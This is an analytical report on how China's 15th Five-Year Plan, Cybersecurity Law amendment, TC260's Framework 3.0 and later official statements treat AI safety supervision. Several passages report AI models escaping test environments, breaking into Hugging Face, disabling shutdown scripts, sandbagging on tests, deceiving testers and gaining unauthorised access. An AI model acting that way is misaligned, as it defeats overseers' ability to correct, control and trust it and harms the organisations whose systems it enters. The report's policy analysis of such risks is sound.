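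The plan's wording on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which the Recommendations had left out, comes from Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo, with two changes. His "technology monitoring" (技术监测) became the slightly more specific "safety monitoring" (安全监测). His verb "build" (构建) became "improve" (健全), which probably doesn't imply that the system now exists, since the drafters used 健全 three times in the same paragraph.

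The Outline does not assign any of these tasks to an agency or set dates for them, and it has no AI safety target. In the table of 20 main indicators submitted to the NPC, the only two under "security" are for grain and energy production. The indicator closest to AI is the share of GDP from the core industries of the digital economy, which should rise from 10.5 percent to 12.5 percent by 2030. The table omits the adoption targets from the AI Plus opinions.

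### How far "safety supervision" came back

In 2024 the Third Plenum ordered officials to 建立人工智能安全监管制度, "establish an AI safety supervision system". The Outline uses nearly all of these words but splits them between two clauses. The clause on new technologies includes "safety supervision" but not "AI". The clause on life-cycle risk includes "AI", "establish" and "system", but has "risk management" (风险管理) in place of "safety supervision".

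The substitution could make a practical difference because a company can manage risk by itself, with an internal committee and a set of forms, whereas supervision requires an authority to check on it. The plan also weakens "establish" by putting "promote" (推动) in front of it. Two chapters earlier, it uses "establish" alone for a system to govern the reasonable use of AI training data (建立人工智能训练数据合理使用制度), which would help developers as well as data owners.

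The framework for new technologies still almost certainly covers AI, because it opens a section on supervision in the part of the plan on digital technology, and the next two sentences are about AI. An official at the CAC could cite it as authority for inspecting models, but could also satisfy it with rules for livestream shopping or delivery drones.

The section's last call for supervision is about platforms, as in the Recommendations, but it is more specific. It covers platform companies' "data, algorithms, traffic and rules", so it applies to AI systems only where a platform runs them.

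Part 14 of the Outline, on national security, does not mention AI, although both plenum texts had put it in their security chapters. It refers only to "key fields" and "emerging fields". Chapter 53, on public safety, covers food, drugs, biotechnology, workplace accidents and disasters. The section on cybersecurity calls for protecting "new technologies and new applications" from attack, which presumably includes AI systems, but this does not cover harm that AI systems might cause.

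Moving AI risk management out of the security part may affect how hard officials work on it. Under Chapter 62, departments must divide up responsibility for binding targets and for tasks in public services, environmental protection and security (安全保障), and make sure somebody bears it. For industrial development and similar tasks, they should create favourable policies, institutions and laws. The drafters did not specify which group AI risk management belongs to, so a ministry could cite the chapter it appears in as grounds for treating it as industrial policy.

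The Outline restores the word "supervision" to its passages on biological and nuclear safety, where the Recommendations had cut it. It says officials should strictly supervise biotechnology research and its applications (严格生物技术研发应用监管) and deepen the safety supervision of first-of-a-kind and new reactors (首堆新堆安全监管). On data security, it calls for better protection and graded management but uses 监管 ("supervision") mainly for platforms' data. The October omission on AI now looks more like ordinary shortening than it did at the time, but the Outline's wording on AI is still less direct than its wording on reactors.

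The NPC session did not change the AI provisions in section 2 of chapter 14 of the March draft. The revisers made small changes nearby, replacing "mobile payment" with "digital payment" and adding "speed up" to a line on the rules for trading data. They also added the low-altitude economy to the list of fields that need legislation, and changed "improve" to "strengthen" in a line on supervising food from farm to table. Since they were willing to adjust wording on supervision, the wording on AI was probably settled before the session began.

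### The risks it names

The section ends with an instruction to crack down, in accordance with the law, on data abuse, deepfakes, leaks of private information and similar conduct (依法打击数据滥用、深度伪造、泄露隐私等行为). These are the only concrete dangers the section names, and all three are things people do rather than faults in AI systems. The August opinions had named three faults of that kind, none of which appears in the Outline.

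It also does not mention the most serious risks in TC260's 2024 framework, including help with biological weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of human control. The general wording could cover all of these. Regulators could use "safety monitoring" or "security assessment" to describe tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, or continued testing mainly for forbidden content.

In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Concordia AI notes that the three examples are narrow but considers the emphasis on general mechanisms sensible for a document that has to last five years. This is only partly convincing, because the drafters were specific about other new hazards. The environment chapter lists four kinds of emerging pollutant (persistent organic pollutants, endocrine disruptors, antibiotics and microplastics) and calls for joint treatment and risk control of all four. The drafters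 could have written a similar list for AI. Perhaps the ministries did not agree on one or nobody thought it necessary.

The project boxes that accompany the chapters contain slightly more on AI safety. In the March draft, the box on frontier research calls for work on "explainable" algorithms, whose decisions people can follow, and for research on AI safety technology and its application. This is the closest the plan comes to supporting technical work on making models safe. The same entry covers AI chips, basic software and new model architectures.

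### Thirty mentions, mostly about building and using AI

In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics reports that the term for AI (人工智能) appears 52 times, up from six in the previous plan. The chapters of the Outline contain 30 of these mentions, and the boxes in the March draft contain the other 22.

| Subject of the mention | Number, out of 30 |
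|---|---|
| Governing AI within China | 4 |
| International AI rules and governance | 3 |
| Effects on jobs | 2 |
| Research, supply, use, training, trade and cooperation | 21 |

Seven of the plan's 30 mentions of AI, or just under a quarter, concern governance at home or abroad. The share was almost the same in the Recommendations, where two of the eight mentions concerned control or security. The text on governance grew a great deal, but so did the rest of the text on AI.

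Chapter 12 covers the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and chapter 13 covers the AI Plus programme, whose six fields in the March draft closely follow those of August 2025. Several words in these chapters sound cautious but serve other purposes. The instruction to build computing facilities in an "orderly" way, for instance, is meant to reduce waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments had raced to build data centres with little regard for demand or electricity supply, and that Beijing wants to decide where new ones go. The instruction to deploy large models in government "safely, steadily and in an orderly way" (安全稳妥有序) is closer to a safety rule, but it includes no tests or limits.

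"Security governance" in chapter 13 again means using AI to govern. The AI Plus box in the draft proposes a security system in which people, "digital humans" and intelligent robots work together. In the only passage where 监管 plainly means the supervision of AI, the same box calls for China to encourage countries to draw up supervision frameworks, technical standards and ethical norms together. It also backs the founding of a World AI Cooperation Organization. The drafters were therefore willing to write directly about supervising AI when the subject was other countries' rules as well as China's own.

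Chapter 12 includes a clause on "exploring pathways" for the development of 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能发展路径), which drew a lot of attention abroad because the term is the usual Chinese translation of AGI. Concordia AI calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023, but warns that the Chinese can also mean "general AI" and doesn't have all the connotations of the English. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose" AI, which stresses the range of uses rather than human-like intelligence. She also points out that the term is missing from the government's 2026 work report, which suggests a longer-term aim.

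Both readings fit the context. The clause follows a list of other lines of research, including software agents, robots and systems of many cooperating machines, and the next sentence calls for general and industry-specific models to develop side by side. Beijing seems to be keeping the option open without committing to it. The clause sets no safety conditions. The same section calls for a system to evaluate models' capabilities (模型能力评估体系), and such tests could reveal dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. But the call is probably about performance, since it appears in a section on innovation.

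### Jobs

Among the harms from AI, the Outline prescribes the most definite response to unemployment. The Recommendations had referred only to the effect of "new technologies" on work, but the Outline names AI and calls for a comprehensive response to its effects on employment and to changes abroad. Chapter 13 is more optimistic and calls on officials to strengthen AI's "job-creation effect" (就业创造效应).

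The March draft's box on employment goes further, ordering officials to establish a mechanism for surveying and responding to AI's effects on jobs, with help for firms to keep workers, retraining and job-search support. It uses "establish" (建立) without the "promote" that softens the clause on life-cycle risk. The plan also sets a ceiling of 5.5 percent for urban unemployment, so officials who ignore the problem may eventually miss a national target, while those who neglect model testing would face no comparable consequence.

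Concordia AI expects jobs to be a recurring theme in AI policy until 2030, and notes that the government had already announced a separate policy document on AI and employment. Jobs are also easier for the government to deal with than most AI risks, because it already has unemployment statistics, training schemes and a labour ministry. It would have to develop much of the expertise needed to judge whether a model might deceive its users or help a terrorist.

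### The other documents of the March session

At its annual session, the NPC also receives reports on the past year's work and plans for the next. Concordia AI compared the AI governance content of three of these reports with the previous year's versions.

| Report | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government work report, delivered by Premier Li Qiang | Large models, AI phones and robots, but nothing on governing AI | First call for "improving AI governance" |
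| NDRC report | Brief reference to building safety and ethics into AI research and use | Advance AI legislation and speed up a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks |
| NPC Standing Committee work report | "Legislative research" on AI, in a list of emerging technologies | The same, with a sentence to itself |

The change in the government work report is small. The December 2025 economic work conference had already called for better AI governance, and the premier's report usually follows that meeting closely. Concordia AI thinks the line may signal more regulation during 2026. Li's remarks on AI were mostly about spreading it faster, especially agents, and about China's lead in open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

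The NDRC, which coordinates AI Plus, included a risk framework in its report, so it had at least listed safety alongside its AI Plus work. The words "speed up" also give the task some urgency that it lacks in the Outline. The framework's inclusion could also mean that an economic planning agency will have a say in how strict it is. The report leaves open which body would enforce it.

The NPC Standing Committee uses the term "legislative research" for topics on which it is not ready to promise a bill. Concordia AI concluded that a comprehensive AI law was not imminent and that lawmakers would keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they did with the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. The justice minister, He Rong, sounded more eager, pledging to "accelerate research and legislation" on AI. Her ministry reviews drafts before the State Council sends them to the legislature, so her remark carries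 some weight, but research could speed up without producing a bill for years.

Other ministers mostly repeated the plan:

- Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, cited a projection that the output of AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030.
- Yin Hejun, the science minister, briefly listed AI among the frontier technologies that need more research. In October he had also spoken about AI governance.
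- Li Lecheng, the industry minister, wanted to "especially emphasize" safety and said that people must use AI, benefit from it and keep it under their control.

Of these ministers, Li Lecheng came closest to addressing the risk of losing control of AI. He stated a principle and proposed no measure, but the remark is notable because his main job is to promote industry.

Some delegates to the session were more alarmed. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control and make cyberattacks far easier. Zhou Hongyi, founder of 360, another security company, spoke of "hacker agents", and Zong Qiang of China Telecom said AI-generated code and faked voices were pushing the success rate of fraud close to 100 percent. All three recommended using AI for defence, and Zong also wanted a dedicated law. Qi-Anxin and 360 would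 be well placed to sell AI defence products.

The most practical proposal came from Miao Wei, a former industry minister who sits on the standing committee of the session's advisory body, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference. In the *People's Daily* he called for an emergency system for AI security involving several departments and regular drills. This would add substance to the Outline's two words on emergency response (应急响应). Delegates' proposals do not bind the government, but Miao's shows that someone who has run a ministry noticed the lack of detail.

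### How analysts judged the plan

The 2026 plan included a set of rules and procedures for governing AI, whereas the previous plan had only briefly called for faster innovation in AI safety technology. Concordia AI's headline that AI safety had entered a five-year plan "for the first time" is therefore too strong, though Concordia AI did acknowledge the earlier mention. It was surprised by the amount of detail in the 2026 plan, since five-year plans are mainly about the economy, but saw no sharp break with the policy of 2024 and 2025.

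The plan takes its four kinds of rules from the Recommendations, its monitoring system from Xi, and much of the rest from the AI Plus opinions. The liability rules and the life-cycle system go beyond the October text, but the plan uses tentative verbs for both. The continuity with earlier texts still matters, because a phrase from a speech, which the Central Committee left out in October, is now in a plan that ministries are legally required to follow.

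Most contributors to the DigiChina forum wrote about topics other than AI safety, and none of them discussed the life-cycle risk system. Mei Danowski of Natto Thoughts wrote at length about cybersecurity, including protecting critical infrastructure, assessing cloud services, preparing backups and fighting cybercrime. Paul Triolo called the plan "more security-driven" than its predecessor because it emphasises chips and software that foreigners cannot cut off. Chorzempa was struck by how often the plan uses the word "accelerate", and saw a resemblance to the American AI Action Plan, since both governments want to develop and spread AI quickly and favour open-source models despite the safety risks. Costigan saw more restraint, at least on AGI. These views are compatible, since Beijing can hurry to deploy current AI while being cautious about what it promises for future systems.

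Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, paid the most attention to regulation. She picked out two methods of supervision from chapter 5, which covers emerging industries. In "sandbox" supervision, regulators let companies try out a product within set limits and write the rules as they learn. She credits this method with helping robotaxis reach more than 20 Chinese cities. In "trigger-based" supervision, regulators leave an industry alone until a concrete problem appears, then step in quickly. She argues that Chinese regulators have taken much the same permissive approach to generative AI, and admits that the sudden interventions can frighten investors.

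Trigger-based supervision works reasonably well when the first failures are small and visible, as with a chatbot that gives bad advice, but poorly when a danger may arrive all at once, as with a model that helps someone design a pathogen. Early warning and life-cycle risk management are meant for the second kind of danger. The Outline thus contains two approaches to new technology, one in the industry chapter and one in the governance chapter. Robots with AI could fall under both, and the Outline does not indicate which should prevail.

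Incentives may matter more than either. Charles Sun of Yale University argued in the forum that Chinese AI companies follow the plan because subsidies, cheap electricity and government contracts make it profitable. Alibaba and Zhipu adapted their products to Chinese chips before anyone required it. The Outline offers money and customers for domestic chips and computing power, but no similar reward for companies that test their models thoroughly or report their own failures.

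## Laws, standards and draft laws since October 2025

On 28 October 2025, the day the Party published the Recommendations, the NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI (Article 20). The article includes the term "safety supervision" (安全监管), which the Recommendations' sentence on AI does not. Xinhua (2025) quoted the Recommendations' sentence in its report on the amendment but did not mention the difference.

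### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

The English text in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* has two paragraphs. In the first, the state takes on five tasks:

- supporting basic AI research and the development of algorithms and other key technologies
- building up training data, computing power and similar infrastructure
- improving ethical norms for AI
- strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision
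- promoting the application and healthy development of AI

The second paragraph is about using AI and other new technologies to protect networks. Both paragraphs describe only actions by the state, so the article sets no specific requirements or prohibitions for companies.

Article 20 was added late in the revision. The CAC released a first draft of the amendment in September 2022 and a new one in March 2025. After the Standing Committee's first reading, some of its members, local governments and members of the public asked for provisions on AI. The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which revises bills between readings, reviewed the text on 28 September, with CAC officials present, and again on 15 October. The Fourth Plenum opened on 20 October, so the legislators probably decided on an AI article without waiting for the Recommendations. In its report on the bill, the committee referred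 in general terms to the Central Committee's decisions and named neither plenum.

The report is dated 24 October, the day after the plenum closed, and its version of the article differs slightly from the one that passed. In Geopolitechs' translation, the committee wanted a separate clause telling the state to "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision". The phrase matches the one in the Third Plenum's 2024 order, apart from the word for "system". The adopted text puts supervision at the end of a list, after monitoring and assessment, and adds the "application" of AI to what the state should promote. The drafters may only have been tidying the text, but the edits shifted its emphasis slightly towards deployment.

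The term for supervising AI for safety entered a national law five days after the Central Committee adopted a text without it. The Party leads the legislature and could easily have had the term removed, which suggests that the leadership had not decided in October to drop the idea. However, the law only says to "strengthen" such supervision and does not repeat the 2024 order to establish it.

### A policy signal or a legal duty

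Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) notes that Article 20 is in chapter 2 of the law, on support and promotion, which describes in general terms what the state will do. Concordia AI considers the article a policy signal that creates no binding obligations for developers. The article addresses no specific risk, not even the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, which would have been an obvious subject for a cybersecurity law.

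Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, agreed that the article has no mechanism for carrying it out. But the firm thought detailed rules or technical standards were likely to follow, because the Cybersecurity Law is a high-level law that regulators fill in later. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) said in a headline that China was reinforcing AI oversight, but described the article mainly as legal support for AI development. A month after the vote, a senior internet official said that Beijing would tighten oversight of AI under the amended law and strengthen its enforcement tools, according to MLex's *Beijing signals tougher AI, cybersecurity enforcement as amended law nears* (2025).

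Concordia AI was describing the text and the official was describing what regulators meant to do, so both can be right. The amendment raises many fines, but its penalties apply only to breaches of specified articles, and Article 20 is not one of them. An AI company that runs an online service is still a network operator and faces the general penalties. If it fails to stop the spread of banned information and the consequences are especially serious, it can now be fined between 2 and 10 million yuan and lose its business licence. The amendment sets no fine for releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

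### What already binds AI companies

Narrower rules impose firmer obligations. The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025 and bind everyone who builds or runs a network in China, or provides services through one. According to Inside Privacy, a company must report a "relatively major" incident within four hours of discovering it, send a full report within 72 hours, and analyse what happened within 30 days of resolving it. Such incidents include a leak of a million people's personal data and a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. An AI company would have to report a leak of that size, but it probably would not have to report that its model deceived testers, since no data would have leaked and nobody would have lost money.

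TC260 issued practice guidelines for AI-specific emergencies on 22 September 2025, a month before the plenum. According to Concordia AI, they sort incidents into four levels of severity, the highest of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, AI service providers should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines are non-binding technical guidance and cover illegal content, data and cyberattacks, but not loss of control.

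Concordia AI connects these guidelines to Xi's April 2025 call for an AI emergency response system. The Recommendations omit that system, but a committee under the CAC's guidance was writing procedures for it in the same months. This is fairly good evidence that the leadership had left some AI safety work to other kinds of document.

The regulation on companion chatbots is another rule aimed at a particular harm. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that it allows such services in principle but sets requirements for providers and forbids AI partners for minors. The regulation covers a small part of the industry and addresses a danger that parents and officials easily understand.

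### The CAC's warning about loss of control

In the summer of 2026, AI models from American companies broke out of their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chinese officials repeatedly referred to these incidents in the following months.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports them at length:

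- flaws in the technology, such as opaque reasoning and bias
- a jump in models' abilities, which makes cyberattacks easier and could lead to "extreme loss of control" (极端失控)
- agents with wide access to users' computers, which attackers could take over
- misuse, from illegal content to breaches of research ethics, and the effect on jobs
- "technological hegemony", meaning export controls and what Wang called untrue test reports that smear other countries' technology

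Wang said that models had bypassed the limits of their test environments and attacked real systems, and that the risk of extreme loss of control required great vigilance. Two years earlier, the CAC's director had discussed only everyday harms, such as fake information, when explaining the Third Plenum. The CAC, the agency most likely to supervise AI, was therefore publicly describing a considerably wider range of dangers than before. The statement imposed no duties, and Wang did not mention the plenums or the Outline in the reported remarks.

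Concordia AI put biology next to loss of control in the headline of its brief on the statement, but Wang's own words on biology were rather mild. Wang said that AI lowers the barrier to entry in biology, genetics and other fields of high ethical risk, which might lead to research that crosses ethical lines. That could include engineering pathogens, but Wang did not mention weapons.

On 15 September, a journalist asked the foreign ministry directly about biological weapons. Spokesman Guo Jiakun's reply, reported in Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026), did not mention biology. He said that China was constantly improving its laws and regulations, policies and systems, application norms and ethical rules. This is the list from the Recommendations with one character changed, but he did not name the source. He also said that officials must get the degree of supervision and governance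 (监管治理) exactly right, and mentioned a framework that TC260 had published the day before.

### Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, following versions in 2024 and 2025. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee wrote it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The article presents the earlier versions as ways of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework's preface alludes to the four "questions of our time" on AI that Xi posed in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Neither the preface nor the statement of principles refers to a plenum or the Outline.

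TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more direct than the previous version about dangerous behaviour by AI systems. One risk it lists as inherent in models is that they may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, bypass protections, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke into outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI is beginning to improve itself, and calls for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

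These are large changes from 2024, when the first version mentioned self-replicating AI but had few technical measures against the most serious dangers. Some of the change came with the second version, in which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks and a much fuller treatment of jobs. The third version has separate sections on agents and on AI in robots, and its nine-page annex on managing the risks of agents is longer than the entire five-page chapter on governance measures.

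TC260 wants both development and safety. It calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点) of the work. The committee says developers should have room for error in regulatory sandboxes, but the authorities should act promptly on threats to the public, national security or human survival. It also calls for arrangements that connect supervision with governance (监管与治理相衔接). It distinguishes the two terms, treating government supervision (监管) as one means of governance (治理), alongside industry self-discipline and public scrutiny.

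The framework is not binding, but companies have reasons to follow it. *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies during inspections. Wen also expects companies that follow it to gain more trust from users. How well this works depends on whether regulators use the framework in inspections, and for the newer risks they would first need tests that can detect deception or hidden abilities.

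Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers the second version, explains why the CAC might prefer this method. After its rules on generative AI, the agency did not hurry to issue more binding rules and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. A framework can be revised quickly, which helps when models change within months. But TC260 had now revised the framework twice, and the dangers it describes had become far more serious without any matching legal duty.

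One principle in the framework is to promote building a system of laws and regulations, technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. The same words appear in commentaries in the Party journal *Qiushi* from July and November 2026, so they presumably come from Xi's speech in Shanghai. The Recommendations had omitted the monitoring and emergency system, but within a year the phrase describing it had become standard in official texts.

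### An AI law returns to the agenda

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) says the 2025 legislative plans of the NPC and the State Council suggested "no rush to pass an AI Law", although AI legislation remained on the agenda. The NPC Standing Committee promised only "legislative research" in March 2026, while the justice minister spoke of speeding up work on AI legislation that year.

On 7 July Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, set out five lines of AI work for the plan period. National Business Daily's report *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026) lists them in order as innovation, applications, cooperation within the industry, international openness, and safety and control. On safety and control, Wang promised faster legislation and named the same three dangers as the Outline, including deepfakes.

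On 31 July the commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, went further and said that the legislative process for an AI law would speed up. He said this aloud, so the punctuation in written reports is the reporters' own. Sina's report *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) puts the law's name in the brackets that Chinese writers use for titles, which implies a single statute called the Artificial Intelligence Law. The Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) has no brackets, so the phrase could just about mean AI law in general.

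On 3 November, at one of the NDRC's press conferences on the new five-year plan, Wang Ruomeng said the government will speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法), according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). This legislation is to be the main framework of the legal system for AI. The government will also improve laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, and set safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin adds that China still has no national law specifically on AI.

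This is a firmer promise than anything in the plenum texts or the Outline, which call for better AI laws without promising a general one. But it comes from a planning agency, which cannot pass laws. For the life cycle, Wang Ruomeng spoke of "safety standards", whereas the Outline has a "risk management system". Standards may be more precise, but they need not be binding.

The rest of the press conference covered ways to make the rules easier to follow and spread AI faster. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that companies will get transition periods, compliance guidance and industry-specific sandboxes, and that the authorities will regularly review the rules and remove outdated ones. In return, developers and operators should manage risks better and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities. A law requiring such disclosure would cover the failures in testing that the incident rules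 probably miss. Phoenix connects the sandboxes to the Outline, which had called for this kind of supervision in emerging industries.

Alongside the rules on AI, Wang Ruomeng announced the next stage of AI Plus, which promotes the technology's use. Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026) describes plans for AI in mining, work at heights and disaster relief, for national testing bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care, and for more detailed programmes in each main industry.

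The word "supervision" came up in connection with safety only in a passage on diplomacy, as in the Outline. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng called on countries to coordinate their supervision frameworks (监管框架), write safety standards together and warn each other of vulnerabilities. Wang added that a Chinese model had recently helped to deal with an international security incident.

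### What the experts' drafts would change

Chinese legal scholars have been writing draft AI laws since before the Third Plenum. The drafts have no official status, but they show what a government bill might contain. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, the lead drafters of the two best-known versions, co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* with Fu Hongyu of Alibaba, Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and others. Scholars at Zhejiang University produced another draft in October 2026.

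According to Concordia AI's summary, the *Science* article proposes harmonising and simplifying the existing rules, perhaps through a single AI law. It describes Chinese regulation as friendly to innovation because the rules concentrate on companies that provide AI services to others and exempt scientific research and the open release of models. The exemption for open release matters a great deal for safety because once a model is published for anyone to download, the company can no longer withdraw it or control its use, and the leading Chinese developers publish many of their best models.

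The group recognized the problem and suggested "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models, given the "extreme risks" of misuse. It also urged Chinese developers to be more open about safety and to support their claims with evidence. This is a notable concession because the group includes employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. But a law that mostly simplified existing rules could reduce companies' burdens without adding any tests for dangerous abilities, and the NDRC's word "comprehensive" would describe such a law equally well.

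### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), signed Qing Yuan. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and that there might even be major risks to human survival. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

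The website had been moving in this direction since the summer. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary of 24 July on the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong Yan retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paper clips. Zhong Yan cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely and Yann LeCun's objection that such fears project human behaviour onto machines, then concluded that more and more people consider the risk real. But Zhong Yan blamed the break-in on America's market-led approach, whereas Qing Yuan blamed no country in the November passage on loss of control, which applies to frontier models in general.

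jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The post also notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that 智能爆发 can mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Sheehan is probably right about the language, and editors of a Central Committee journal are unlikely to print such a sentence carelessly. It is one sentence in a long essay, however, and most of the essay is about global inequality in AI, slow international negotiations and American export controls.

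Qing Yuan's proposals are also much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan asks for reasonable room for industry to experiment, for safety red lines, and for the system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay says countries should start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This may be realistic diplomacy, but it postpones dealing with the danger to human survival. The essay cites Xi's July speech as its guide and mentions neither plenum nor the Outline. It is a journal article and not binding, though officials read *Qiushi* for signs of what their superiors consider important.

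### Who supervises AI at the end of 2026

| Document or statement | Issued by | Legal force | Reference to the plenums or the Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | NPC Standing Committee | Law, but addressed to the state and without penalties | None |
| Statement on five AI risks, 1 September 2026 | An official of the CAC | None | None reported |
| Framework 3.0, 14 September 2026 | TC260, under the CAC's guidance | None; guidance for developers, operators and users | None in the preface or principles |
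| Announcement on AI legislation, 3 November 2026 | An official of the NDRC | None until a law passes | Part of a series on the 15th Five-Year Plan |
| Essay on global AI governance, 16 November 2026 | *Qiushi* | None | None; cites Xi's July 2026 speech |

No single agency or statute yet amounts to the AI safety supervision system that the Third Plenum ordered. These texts cite Xi's speeches, the Global AI Governance Initiative or the Central Committee's decisions in general, but do not describe themselves as carrying out the Third Plenum's order. Officials do not always name the task they are working on, so this omission does not prove that they have forgotten it, but it makes the system hard to trace.

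The CAC comes closest to being the AI supervisor. It registers chatbots and can keep them off the market, receives incident reports, guides TC260 and took part in drafting the Cybersecurity Law amendment. Its pre-launch checks still mainly cover content, and no registration test or penalty enforces its strongest warnings about loss of control. Article 20 of the amended law is the closest thing to a statute establishing a supervisor, since it brings AI and safety supervision together in a national law. It does not specify who should supervise whom, or what the supervisor may do when a model is dangerous.

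Other bodies also have important roles. The NDRC announces the legislation, the justice ministry reviews bills, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), SAMR has coordinated 15 technical bodies on standards for particular industries. It has also worked with several other countries on a proposed international standard, a guideline for generative AI risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. This division of labour is normal in Chinese government, and several agencies could form a supervision system under one set of rules. No such set of rules exists at present, and a developer whose model behaved deceptively in a test would have no obvious authority to report it to.

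A comprehensive AI law could supply both the rules and the authority. The original Cybersecurity Law had its first reading in June 2015 and took effect two years later, in June 2017. If an AI law took equally long, the NPC Standing Committee would need a bill by about October 2027 to have it in force by the deadline of 1 October 2029. The NDRC did not give a date for a bill in its November announcement.
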